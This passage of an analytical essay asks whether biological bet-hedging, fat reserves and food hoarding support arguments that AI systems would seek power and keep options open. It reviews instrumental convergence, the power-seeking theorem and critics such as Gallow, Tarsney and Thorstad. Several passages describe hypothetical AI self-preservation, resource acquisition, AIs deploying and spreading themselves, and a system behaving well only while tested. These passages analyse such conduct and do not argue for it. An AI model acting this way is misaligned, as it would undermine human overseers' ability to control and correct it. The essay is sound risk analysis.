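The same trait can also be insurance in one setting and a hedge in another. Large seeds survive bad conditions better than small ones, but a plant can make fewer of them. Large seeds may still give the most surviving offspring on average if they scatter widely enough to meet the whole range of conditions in a single year, which would make them insurance. They can be a true hedge when all of a plant's seeds face the same weather.

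### A sure thing against a gamble

*Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* simulates individuals that choose between a sure payoff of 1.8 and a gamble that pays 0.2 or 3.8 with equal chances. The gamble pays 2 on average, so an individual that wants as many offspring as possible should take it. Whether selection favours taking it depends on how many such decisions an individual makes before it reproduces, and on whether gamblers win and lose together.

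Take first the case in which they always do. With one decision per lifetime, a genotype of gamblers multiplies by 3.8 in half of all generations and by 0.2 in the rest. Its long-run growth factor is √(3.8 × 0.2), or about 0.87, so it shrinks while the cautious genotype grows. With more decisions, good and bad luck begin to cancel out within each life, and a lifetime of nothing but losses becomes rare. The formula in the paper gives these values per decision:

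| Decisions per lifetime | Gamble (geometric mean) | Sure option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.78 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.91 | 1.8 |

At five decisions the two are almost level, and at ten the gamble wins.

If instead each gambler's luck is independent, the risk is idiosyncratic and selection favors the option with the higher average payoff, as in the 60/40 example. Gambling then spreads even if individuals make only one decision per lifetime, although half of the gamblers leave hardly any offspring. In the simulations, which followed populations of 5,000 over 2,000 seasons, populations came to gamble almost all the time when the correlation between individuals' payoffs was 0 or 0.25, however many decisions each individual made. Caution spread only when individuals made few decisions and their luck was largely shared.

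Bet-hedging should hardly affect how an animal forages, because it forages many times before it breeds, so selection should favour whatever raises its expected fitness. Bet-hedging could matter more for when an animal migrates or how many eggs it lays, because it makes these choices only a few times and bad weather may harm every animal that chose wrongly. A store of fat results from many feeding decisions, which is one more reason to regard it as insurance rather than bet-hedging.

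Selection on expected fitness can also favour risk-taking. A bird that will starve tonight unless it finds an unusually large meal should take the risky patch, since a safe but small meal would not save it. In a second version of the simulation, individuals that were low on energy could gamble in this way, which raised their expected fitness by roughly 5 to 10%. Caution evolved there only when animals made one or perhaps two decisions per lifetime, and only if both their condition and their luck in foraging were strongly correlated. Unpredictability can therefore make an individual bold or careful, depending on how much energy it already has.

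Anyone who argues from birds to AI has in effect dropped bet-hedging from the argument. The remaining argument is that reserves raise an agent's expected success in some conditions, and that a process that selects for expected success will tend to produce agents that keep reserves in those conditions. This argument is reasonable, and the objection about genotypes and lineages does not apply to it, but dormant seeds and switching bacteria are not evidence for it. It also has to be made separately for each kind of agent, based on what the agent is trying to do and what it would have to give up to keep a reserve.

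### Hoards

Hoarding food looks more like the behaviour that worries AI researchers than storing fat does, because a hoard lies outside the body and the animal has to defend it. Daw, Beheim and Wascher (2025), in *Evolutionary drivers of caching behaviour in corvids*, note that hoarding has evolved repeatedly in vertebrates and invertebrates and makes individuals more resilient when food is variable. Tal and Tran list squirrels as possible bet-hedgers, but under the arithmetic-mean test their hoarding counts as insurance instead if it improves a squirrel's own expected survival.

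A willow tit may hide 50,000 food items a year, each in a different place. According to Brodin, small flocks of hoarding tits hold a large territory all winter and keep out others of their species. The most specialised hoarders have a hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in spatial memory, about twice as large for their body weight as that of tits that do not hoard. Mountain chickadees prefer to hide food out of sight of nuthatches, which steal it, but do not seem to mind being seen by juncos, which do not steal it. These individual birds accumulate resources, control land and hide information from rivals, all of which probably help them survive the winter.

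Yet great tits and blue tits also face northern winters, and they store no food. They wander over a wider area in loose flocks and eat almost anything edible. Great tits are also the better problem-solvers, and in Sweden some have learned to drum on beehives in winter until the bees come out. Species within one family of birds have thus responded to hard, uncertain winters either by hoarding or by improvising, so we can't assume that hoarding is the expected response.

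A large hoard also doesn't imply that its owner is worried about the future. *Responses of coal tits (Periparus ater) to aversive food* reports that black-capped chickadees hoard more as the days get shorter, and that researchers have said relatively little about the rules by which tits decide whether to store an item. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* examined whether jays plan ahead or follow a simpler rule of storing more food wherever they have found food less often. In one of the tests, the individual birds' choices were inconclusive. A hoarder clearly has some urge to hide food, but it may not want security, and an urge to hide seeds gives little reason to expect an interest in resources of every kind.

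Hoarding birds, at least, do not seem to substitute stored food for body fat. In *Management of fat reserves and food caches in tufted titmice (Parus bicolor)*, half of the birds also became heavier when their food supply was unpredictable. The results contradicted the hypothesis that hoarding birds respond to uncertainty by storing more food instead of gaining weight.

### Human fat

In their insurance hypothesis, Nettle and colleagues propose that humans, like birds, have evolved to store more fat when food seems insecure, and that this helps explain why obesity in rich countries is concentrated among the poor. Researchers usually use questionnaires to measure food insecurity, which means limited or uncertain access to adequate food.

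In their meta-analysis of 125 studies, the odds of high body weight were 21% higher among people who reported food insecurity (95% confidence interval 14 to 29%), and adjusting for income and similar factors made little difference. But the association held only for adult women in high-income countries. It was not statistically significant in men or children, and it was close to zero overall in low- and middle-income countries. More than half of the associations, 178 of 301, came from the United States. Nettle and colleagues accept that insurance alone cannot explain the distribution of obesity.

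Later work has not settled the question. *The Direct and Moderating Effect of Food Insecurity on Obesity* found a higher risk of obesity among severely food-insecure people in an upper-middle-income country, with no significant difference between the sexes. By contrast, *Food Insecurity and Adolescent Obesity in the United States* linked obesity to moderate but not severe food insecurity, and attributed the pattern to poor diet. Families short of money buy cheap processed food, which can cause weight gain without any evolved response to uncertainty.

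The mechanism matters even more for an argument about motives, because animals with an insecure food supply may get fat without eating more. *Food insecurity as a cause of adiposity* (Bateson and Pepper, 2023) finds that food insecurity causes bouts of overeating, but finds no good evidence that it raises total intake. Animals on unpredictable food seem to extract more energy from what they eat and to burn less. In one of the starling experiments in *Food insecurity increases energetic efficiency, not food consumption*, birds on an insecure supply were more motivated to forage but still ate less overall. So a body can build up a reserve partly by adjusting its metabolism, and that part of the process may have nothing to do with what the individual wants.

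### Flexible individuals

Rick Potts, who directs the Smithsonian Institution's Human Origins Program, has proposed a broader effect of unpredictability, which he calls variability selection. In the 2016 interview *Climate and human evolution*, he traces the idea to his fieldwork at Olorgesailie in southern Kenya. The sediments there record a lake that repeatedly formed and disappeared over a million years, with droughts and eruptions in between. The large grazing animals that dominated the early record died out about half a million years ago, and smaller relatives with more varied diets outlived them. For example, a giant baboon that lived on grass, *Theropithecus*, died out, while the common baboon, *Papio*, which eats nearly anything, still lives there.

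Potts argues that our ancestors survived similar upheavals because they, too, were adaptable. Large brains helped them process many kinds of information, tools gave them access to many foods, and company helped when survival was at stake. The genes that spread let their bearers adjust their diet or behaviour to new conditions. Under variability selection, every individual can therefore cope with change, whereas in the 60/40 mix each individual has one fixed behaviour and only the genotype copes.

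Lineages may still play a part. *Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo* separates the challenges that individuals meet within a lifetime or a few generations from fluctuations over many thousands of years, which can wipe out whole populations that lack the traits to withstand them. The survival of *Papio* could be an example of either. In *Through Time and Across Traits*, Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026), who favour a rival explanation based on the declining size of prey, cite an analysis that places 64 to 88% of the increase in human brain size within lineages and attributes the rest to the replacement of some species by others. That fits selection among individuals, though it does not show that a variable climate was the cause. Potts's evidence, that major steps in human evolution coincided with the longest periods of climatic instability in Africa, is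 suggestive but only a correlation.

If Potts is right, unpredictability has produced at least one kind of creature that can learn what has changed and choose how to respond. This is closer to keeping options open than storing fat is, and it is biology's best support for the second step of the inference. It supports the third step much less. Flexibility gives an animal power in the sense that it can achieve many different goals, but this power is an ability the animal inherits and develops, not a stock of resources it sets out to gain. A baboon that can live on almost anything has, if anything, less reason to guard any one source of food.

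## The view that AI would keep options open because of its goals, whatever evolution did

The best-known argument that AI systems would gather resources and keep their options open is based on an agent's goals rather than on biology. Money, energy, computing power and continued existence help an agent achieve almost any goal, so an agent that plans well will try to secure them. If that is right, it hardly matters to the conclusion about AI whether evolution produced bet-hedging in genotypes or in individuals.

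### An argument without ancestors

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

The version that most later work discusses comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which combines two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. For example, a very intelligent system could want only to count grains of sand. The instrumental convergence thesis is that achieving certain intermediate goals makes success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many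 intelligent agents are likely to pursue those intermediate goals.

Self-preservation is the simplest case. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it is still around, so it has a reason to survive even if it fears nothing and places no value on survival as such. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" for this reason, and points out that people file tax returns without a drive to do so.

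The paper discusses evolution mainly to contrast evolved minds with artificial ones. An intelligent alien would have evolved and might well care about food, injury or its offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of them. Bostrom allows for one exception, a digital copy of a human brain, which might inherit human motives. He therefore accepts from the start much of what the objection about lineages is meant to establish. He assumes only that a capable AI system would work out for itself that security is useful, not that it has inherited any creature's wish for security.

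### What the power-seeking theorem counts

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* turned part of this reasoning into mathematics. Its setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, actions that lead from one state to another with fixed probabilities, and a reward for each state. A very small example shows what the main theorem counts:

```
start ──> off
start ──> room ──> A
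          room ──> B
```

Off, A and B are final, so an agent that reaches one of them stays there. Suppose that the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, which means that rewards it collects on the way make no difference. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can go to the three final states in six ways:

| Off | A | B | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | switch off |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | switch off |
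| 1 | 3 | 2 | enter the room |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | enter the room |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | enter the room |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | enter the room |

Staying on is best in four cases out of six. Other rewards give a similar result, because for every arrangement that makes "off" the best state, swapping the rewards of "off" and A makes A the best. With a hundred final states reachable from the room and no two rewards equal, switching off is best in only one in 101 arrangements. In the theorem, "most" means that, whatever rewards one starts with, at least as many of their rearrangements favour the larger set of final states as favour the smaller one.

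The paper measures a state's power by the average reward an agent would get from it by acting optimally, across many possible reward functions. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, "off" has a power of 1/2 and the room has a power of 2/3, which is the expected value of the larger of two such numbers.

More power does not always make a move better. In another of the paper's examples, one position gives access to three final states and has a power of 3/4, while a second gives access to only two of them and has a power of 2/3. Yet heading for the second is optimal with probability 2/3, because going through the first is a detour if the agent's favourite state is one of those two.

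The agent in the theorem knows its own rewards, and only the observer is uncertain about them. In the example, an agent that enters the room to reach A has no use for B. It enters because its favourite state is there, and a large region is more likely to contain that state than a small one. An observer may describe this as keeping options open, but the agent is not waiting to learn anything, so the theorem is not about option value in the economist's sense.

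The theorem also does not show that unpredictable surroundings increase power-seeking. It requires the larger region to contain a copy of the smaller one, and the paper notes that irregular randomness in the environment can make this condition hard to meet. The paper only conjectures that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### What unpredictability adds

Suppose an agent must choose between two projects, one worth 10 and the other worth nothing. It thinks each is equally likely to be the one worth 10. If it commits to one now, it can expect 5. It can instead keep both projects going for a while, which reduces its return by 2.

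| | Learns the answer before choosing | Never learns the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Commit now | 5 | 5 |
| Keep both options open | 8 | 3 |

If the answer arrives in time, the agent picks the right project and gets 10 − 2 = 8, which is 3 more than it would get by committing. If no answer comes, the agent still has to guess and has lost the 2. The uncertainty about the projects is the same in both columns, but staying flexible is worth the 2 only in the left one.

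Intermediate cases follow a simple rule. Let p be the agent's confidence in the project it currently prefers, and q the chance that it learns the answer in time. Committing is worth 10p, and waiting is worth 10q + 10p(1 − q) − 2, so waiting is better if

q(1 − p) > 0.2

At even odds, the agent should wait if it has more than a 40% chance of finding out which option is better. If it is already 90% sure, it should commit even if it is certain to find out later, because the expected payoff is 9 for committing and 8 for waiting. Greater uncertainty therefore favours keeping options open only to the extent that the agent can expect to resolve it.

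The example depends on the cost of 2. As Tarsney explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), a well-known theorem by I. J. Good shows that free information never leaves an agent that maximises expected utility worse off in expectation, because the agent can always ignore what it learned and do what it would have done anyway. But waiting is rarely free, and Tarsney accepts that most real choices open some possibilities and close others.

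Unlike options, reserves can be useful even if the agent learns nothing in advance. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a shock that would destroy 10 units of an agent's resources, and the agent could absorb it by spending 1 unit on a general reserve. The reserve prevents an average loss of 2 units, so it is worth having. If the agent knew what kind of shock to expect, it might do better to spend 0.5 units on a specific safeguard. But if there are five possible kinds, each with a 4% chance, a safeguard against any one of them prevents an average loss of only 0.4 units, so only the general reserve is worth having.

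Unpredictability can therefore give an agent a reason to hold a reserve useful in many kinds of trouble, much as a small bird carries fat for cold nights and days without food. This does not mean the agent should hold as much as it can. Once one reserve covers the loss, a second lowers the agent's payoff by another 1 and prevents no further loss.

### Useful to have, or worth going after?

Being a billionaire would help most people with most of their projects, yet few try to become one. Gallow uses this example in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) to separate the claim that resources would be valuable to have from the claim that it would be rational to pursue them. Bostrom's thesis combines the two. The second claim also depends on what the agent would have to give up, how likely the pursuit is to fail and what else the agent could do. If an agent's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk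 as soon as possible, hoarding resources first would only delay the delivery.

Gallow then assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are random, and asks what can still be predicted about its choices. In a one-off decision, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two courses of action. But when there are more than two courses of action, some biases appear, including one towards choices that lead to further choices.

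In Gallow's example, an agent is offered a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. If there are five prizes and their values are drawn independently from the same distribution, the first has an even chance of being better than any particular later prize, but only a one-in-five chance of being the best. The agent will therefore wait on the first day four times out of five.

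A defender of instrumental convergence can draw more from this than Gallow does. "Take the first prize" and "wait for the third" are equally likely to be the better plan, yet most plans begin with waiting. In the same way, a random agent might be equally likely to prefer either of two detailed plans, even though nearly all of the best plans begin by acquiring resources. Predicting behaviour requires knowing how the best plans begin, and comparing plans in pairs does not settle that.

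Gallow replies, in effect, that a bias towards more choices is not a bias towards safety. Suppose an agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette. If it survives the round, it faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so an agent that has random desires and fixes its plan in advance is much more likely to play. The case relies on giving full weight to odd desires, such as wanting to stop after exactly three rounds. But anyone who finds those desires too strange to count should be equally wary of the theorem about power, which gives every rearrangement of an agent's rewards the same weight.

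Another of Gallow's results bears directly on unpredictability. If desires for different outcomes are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then the expected value of an act, seen from outside, has a standard deviation of

σ × √(p₁² + p₂² + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the act's possible outcomes. This equals σ for an act with a certain outcome, but only half as much for one with four equally likely outcomes. The second act averages over many likes and dislikes, so it is less often the best choice, and also less often the worst. Gallow infers that a random agent is somewhat less likely to pursue new technology or improve its own mind if the results are hard to foresee. So the unpredictability of power itself can count against seeking it.

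### How much power, and for which agents

Tarsney responds to Gallow and other sceptics with a partial defence of convergence. On Tarsney's account, an agent's power depends on the range of lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, that it can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with a random utility function is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly might, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get there.

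Few real choices are so one-sided. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can have one of two kinds of power. It can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely, or it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. The better choice depends on what the agent is like:

| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Promote one outcome |
|---|---|---|
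| Finds one outcome bad and the rest good | 1 | 5/6 |
| Finds one outcome good and the rest bad | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The figures are the chances of a good outcome. Tarsney uses cases like this to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. The example also shows why some agents would value reserves more than others. An agent content with nearly any outcome mainly wants protection against disaster, while one hard to please may prefer to stake its reserve on the outcome it wants.

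Incompleteness matters less when near-total control is within reach. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty would have little reason to prefer another position, unless getting there meant giving up a lot or the agent could already expect to do very well. Tarsney expects convergence to be much less useful for prediction in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options.

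Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for an AI catastrophe requires three claims: that power would help an agent, that the agent will pursue it, and that many agents would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. For example, Thorstad hopes to be paid every month but would not rob a bank, even though the money would be useful. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which can seek power without wanting to destroy all their rivals.

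Thorstad also objects to the theorem's method of counting. Suppose the single "off" state in the small graph above is replaced by three states in which the agent only counts sheep. It can move freely among them but can never leave them. Three of the five possible final states are now harmless, so if no two rewards are equal, a harmless state is best in three fifths of the arrangements. By this count, most agents will now end up in a harmless state, even though nothing important has changed.

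One could object that a sensible agent would regard the three sleepy states as the same. Thorstad agrees, but then the rewards can no longer vary independently, which undermines the original count too. A defender could reply that an agent might care about the differences between A and B, but not about the differences between ways of counting sheep. That seems right, but it replaces the counting argument with a claim about what agents are likely to care about.

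Thorstad argues that rearranging an agent's values reveals little about how it will behave. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would be a robber if the two numbers were swapped. That doesn't mean this person came close to being one, and adding more crimes to the list wouldn't bring them any closer. Whether an AI system could easily have ended up with other values depends on how it learns and how it was trained, neither of which the theorem models.

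Tarsney can accept much of this and still think the remaining risk is too high, since even a 50% chance (an illustrative figure, not an estimate) that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be alarming.

Some critics dispute an earlier step in the reasoning. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, holds that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, goal preservation should be removed from Bostrom's list, although even Gallow partly accepts it.

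### From optimal policies to trained systems

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* concerns agents that always act optimally, and it cautions that learned policies rarely do. In one of its examples, the left side of a fork leads to two final states that are easy to reach. The right side leads to three, but two of them each require one exact action, and the number of possible actions has ten billion zeros. The right side offers more power to an optimal agent, but the left side offers more to an agent that learns by trial and error, because that agent will almost certainly never find those two actions.

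According to the same paper, its main conclusions should carry over to learned policies, and the example gives some reason to think they would apply better as agents improve. Researchers have since tried to relax the assumption of optimality. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) argue, in the words of their title, that power-seeking "can be probable and predictive for trained agents". But Tarsney notes that the theorems from reinforcement learning still assume an agent that maximises, or was trained to maximise, a sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. The theorems don't show whether today's training produces such agents.

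### The goals the argument needs

None of these difficulties concerns lineages. The bet-hedging objection is that we can't infer what individuals want from the success of their genotype, and the argument from goals doesn't make that inference. The agent that gives up 2 to keep both projects going later gets the 10 itself, whereas a dark rabbit in a snowy winter gains nothing from its genotype's hedge.

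Software complicates this view a little because many running copies can share one goal. Bostrom notes that a system that can easily duplicate itself may have little reason to preserve any particular copy. A copy might then accept being shut down as long as others carry on. But if the copies want the same result, each still has a reason to make sure some of them have the means to achieve it. One copy's indifference to its own survival would therefore be weak evidence that the copies as a group don't seek power.

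The argument still needs a premise about the goals that real AI systems have. These goals must extend far enough into the future for reserves and options to be useful, and further resources must continue to help achieve them. The system must also lack any aversion to taking power that is strong enough to outweigh the benefit. The orthogonality thesis does not supply this premise, since it concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and training may make some of them far more likely than others. Gallow raises this doubt and sets it aside, and Tarsney says explicitly that nothing in the defence of convergence shows that the goals of actual AI agents are anything like random.

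Developers do not choose goals at random either. They try to reward what they want, but they may specify it badly, or a system may learn something else that was correlated with it in training. A system whose goal is to finish its current task and then stop could use a small reserve at most. If its goal is instead to get as much of something as possible, for as long as possible, it could use almost any amount of resources, and it would have that reason to seek them whether or not bet-hedging had ever evolved.

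## Whether evolution is a fair comparison for AI development

Unlike the argument from goals, the evidence from seeds, bacteria and birds applies to AI only if natural selection is similar enough to AI development. AI researchers have debated this similarity mainly through the example of contraception. Selection shaped humans to leave descendants, yet many choose not to, and some researchers conclude that an AI system may likewise pursue something other than what its developers trained it for. The debate also matters for bet-hedging because much of it is about which part of an AI system corresponds to a genotype and which to an individual.

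### Genomes, brains and weights

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues in detail against the comparison. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly grow and the methods that kept it well-behaved stop working. Pope's reasoning applies more widely, because it describes evolution as two processes, one inside the other. The inner process is learning. A human brain making only two adjustments a second would make about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, but most of what a generation learns is lost when it dies. The outer process is selection, which takes a single step each generation by slightly changing the mix of genes. Genes shape what a person wants only indirectly, by building a brain that learns from its own reward signals, and those signals do not include genetic fitness.

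Gradient training has no outer process like evolution. It adjusts the network's weights directly, and each step builds on the last. A trained network therefore corresponds to a brain that has been learning, not to a genome. Pope considers learning within a lifetime a better guide to AI than evolution, though only because evolution is such a poor guide. On this view, dormant seeds are irrelevant to AI, and a great tit's fat reserve is relevant only insofar as the bird learned to carry it.

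Researchers disagree about how much of what animals want is learned. In his answer to *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, a question posted by CuriousApe11 (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm. But he also mentions a rival school, including the psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, that gives learning a smaller role. If that school is right, genes determine more of what an animal wants, and a genome is more like a set of weights.

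Pope compares evolution to a car maker run by space clowns, whose cars explode because they have landmines for hubcaps, and argues that other car makers can learn nothing from the explosions. Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence*, replies that if such a firm had dominated the market, this would be evidence about whether organisations notice obvious dangers. More generally, one process can be evidence about another even if their causes differ. Mowshowitz also argues that if humans had turned out to pursue genetic fitness consciously, it would be strange not to become more hopeful about AI, so the fact that they did not must be some evidence too.

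Pope also says that people in the ancestral and modern environments are separate "training runs", rather than one system that behaved differently when its surroundings changed. Mowshowitz is not reassured, because if wants depend so heavily on the details of training, developers who keep training new systems on new data by new methods should expect those systems' wants to vary.

Pope answers that an observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. If the peculiarities of evolution would have produced the human outcome with or without a general tendency, that outcome is no evidence of one. Mowshowitz accepts the principle but doubts that the outcome was so certain.

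The same test works for hedging. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to the claim that optimisation in unpredictable conditions generally makes agents want reserves. With some illustrative figures, two observations would change that belief as follows:

| Observation | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant seeds | 90% | 90% | 30% |
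| Birds that store extra fat | 90% | 60% | 39% |

Dormant seeds are not evidence of a general tendency to want reserves, because Cohen's formula predicts dormancy from yields and survival rates whether or not anything wants reserves. The birds are some evidence if they would have been less likely to store fat without that tendency. Pope would presumably say they were equally likely to store it either way, since the balance between the risks of starvation and predation explains their fat well enough.

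If evolution is not a fair comparison for AI development, both sides of the argument about bet-hedging lose evidence. Small birds would no longer be evidence that AI systems want reserves, nor dormant seeds evidence that they do not. The logical part of the objection to the inference would still hold, because it does not depend on any resemblance between evolution and AI development.

### Whether selection has a target

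Kaj Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) questions a different part of the comparison, the premise that evolution optimised humans for fitness at all. Sotala imagines a breeder who likes light-coloured moths. The breeder has 36 light moths, 48 intermediate ones and 16 dark ones, and breeds all of the light ones, three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. Each moth carries two copies of a colour gene. If every breeding moth passes on 100 copies, the light version of the gene goes from 120 copies to 5,400 and the dark version from 80 to 2,600, which gives them fitnesses of 45 and 32.5.

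The breeder was selecting for pale wings, and the two fitnesses only measure how strong that selection was. The arithmetic is the same if birds do the selecting by eating the moths they can see. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) also argues that fitness, under each of four definitions, can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection.

The traits that natural selection favours keep changing. Some bacteria make a toxin together with its antidote, which helps them while their neighbours have no defence. Once every survivor is immune, making the toxin wastes energy, so selection removes the toxin and later the antidote. Making both then becomes an advantage again. Sotala sees no single goal in this cycle that a bacterium could have inherited.

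The argument supports the objection when applied to bet-hedging. Geometric mean fitness indicates which germination fraction will spread, but a seed inherits a probability of germinating, not a preference for steady growth. *Optimization of inclusive fitness* (Grafen, 2006) defends the older view that selection tends to produce organisms that act as if they were maximising their inclusive fitness, which also counts the help they give to relatives. Even this view doesn't establish what motivates them, since an organism can act as if it were maximising something it has no notion of.

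Sotala is mildly hopeful about AI because people still want most of what selection favoured, such as sex, children and their children's survival. Foragers limited their families by infanticide long before modern contraception, so weighing children against other things is not new. An AI system that developers train for one constant purpose might therefore keep to it even more reliably than people have kept to the goals that selection favoured. Sotala calls this weak evidence at best and is wary of analogies in general.

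A commenter on the post objected that the breeder and the birds are not alike. The breeder chooses a colour and that choice determines survival, whereas in the wild the surroundings determine which moths survive and colour follows. Survival is therefore closer to being the target in the wild than any colour is. The commenter also pointed out that some AI training has shifting targets. A program that learns Go by playing against versions of itself may be rewarded for a tactic only until its opponents learn to counter it. Sotala replied that such a program is rewarded for winning throughout, whereas selection favours the bacterial toxin at one time and its absence at another.

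Another reply to *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, and a harder one to answer, is that any criterion selects for everything that happens to match it in the circumstances at hand. Reinforcement learning will therefore produce whatever most simply matches human values on the training data, even if the criterion stays constant.

Suppose developers train an agent on tasks in which files sometimes vanish, and it scores better when it makes backups. Sotala's reasoning suggests that the agent will go on making backups. But "copy a file before changing it" and "keep spare resources of every kind" may fit the training tasks equally well, and only the second would extend to money or computing power. Humans have some broad motives like the second. None of our ancestors could have eradicated smallpox, but the people who did acted on curiosity, altruism and a fear of disease, which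 are all very old. A narrow habit of making backups is therefore much less worrying than a general wish for security, and we cannot tell from natural history which of the two training will produce.

### When selection amounts to a gradient step

Defenders of the comparison can also appeal to mathematics. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) studies a very simple form of evolution with a single neural network. A program adds a small random number to every parameter and measures the loss again. If the loss has not risen, the program keeps the change. If the loss has risen by ΔU, it keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔU), where a larger β makes this less likely, and otherwise restores the old network.

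With one parameter the effect is easy to calculate. Let the loss rise by 2 for each unit that the parameter increases, let mutations of +0.01 and −0.01 be equally likely, and let β be 1. The program always keeps the downhill mutation, and it keeps the uphill one about 98% of the time. On average the parameter moves downhill by

½ × 0.01 − ½ × 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0001

per mutation. On a slope twice as steep the program keeps about 96% of uphill mutations, and the average movement doubles. With many parameters, each one drifts in proportion to its own slope, which is the step that gradient descent calculates directly. Whitelam and colleagues prove that in the limit of small mutations the procedure is gradient descent plus random noise, with a learning rate of βσ²/2, where σ is the typical size of a mutation. Their simulations show that the match can also hold for mutations of finite size.

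The connection between evolution and AI training is real but loose. A search that can test only tiny changes in random directions gets information only about the local slope, so we should expect it to follow that slope on average. The noise also differs. In ordinary training, it comes from the choice of examples in each batch, which can push two parameters in the same direction together, whereas random mutations push each parameter independently.

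*Genes did misalignment first* treats natural selection and gradient descent as analogous, and cites conditions set out by Oly Sourbut under which they are equivalent. The simplest version needs all of these:

- The objective stays fixed.
- The genome consists of a fixed number of continuously varying quantities.
- Mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction.
- The population never contains more than one or two competitors.
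- Individuals do not exchange genes.

Two of the proof's conditions exclude bet-hedging. If the objective never changes, there are no good and bad years to hedge against. A genotype with only one bearer also gains nothing by randomising. In the 60/40 example, a lone individual that always chooses action a has a 60% chance of leaving offspring, while one that randomises in the winning proportions has a chance of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. Whitelam and colleagues stress that their result needs no population, and they exclude more complicated schemes in which whole populations evolve. So the proof cannot show that gradient training produces bet-hedging as biological evolution does, because it holds only under conditions where bet-hedging would not evolve.

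### Selection among models

Selection might still act on finished models. Developers release many of them, customers adopt some and abandon others, and developers build on the successful ones. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) bases the argument that selection would favor selfish AI systems on the general claim that natural selection operates on any systems that compete and vary.

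*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on the same argument, uses "selfish" for traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. One of its examples is an AI that helps people develop more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to interpret, which reduces human control. A system can do this without wanting influence, for instance because its users reward results and do not ask how it got them. In such cases, as with a dormant seed, a trait can help a lineage succeed without the individual having any motive to bring that about. The loss of control is just as serious, but the example is not evidence that the AI wants influence.

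According to Boudry and Friederich, however, Hendrycks also expects selection to give AI systems instinctive drives for self-preservation, dominance and resource accumulation. In reply, they add to the example of the docile cow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who describes evolution as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. They argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more that intelligent agents direct it with foresight. AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but the people who choose among the variants want helpful and obedient systems. Even a ruthless market need not favour selfish systems, since customers have little use for them.

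Domestication is an imperfect comparison for AI development because breeders can select only for traits they can observe. They can notice that a dog bites, but an AI system might behave well whenever its developers are testing it and badly at other times. Boudry and Friederich's argument is therefore strongest for traits that customers notice in daily use.

It also applies only while people do the selecting. In the abstract of a talk that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, Boudry accepts that AI systems left to "go feral" under blind evolution could become very dangerous. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he finds it strange that many people who worry about AI neglect selection, since it is proven to produce selfish and aggressive creatures and works in software as well as in living things. He considers the argument from goals speculative by comparison, and objects in *Why AI Is Not About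 to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that it rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. If he is right, it matters a great deal who or what selects AI systems.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, describes a paper on "evolvable AI" by three biologists and AI scholars who dispute the more optimistic view that people will stay in charge of the selecting. As The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports, they point to test platforms on which an AI could deploy itself, acquire resources and write code that spreads itself. They also cite simulated worlds in which parasites and cheats evolved from simple copying.

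### Copies of a model as a lineage

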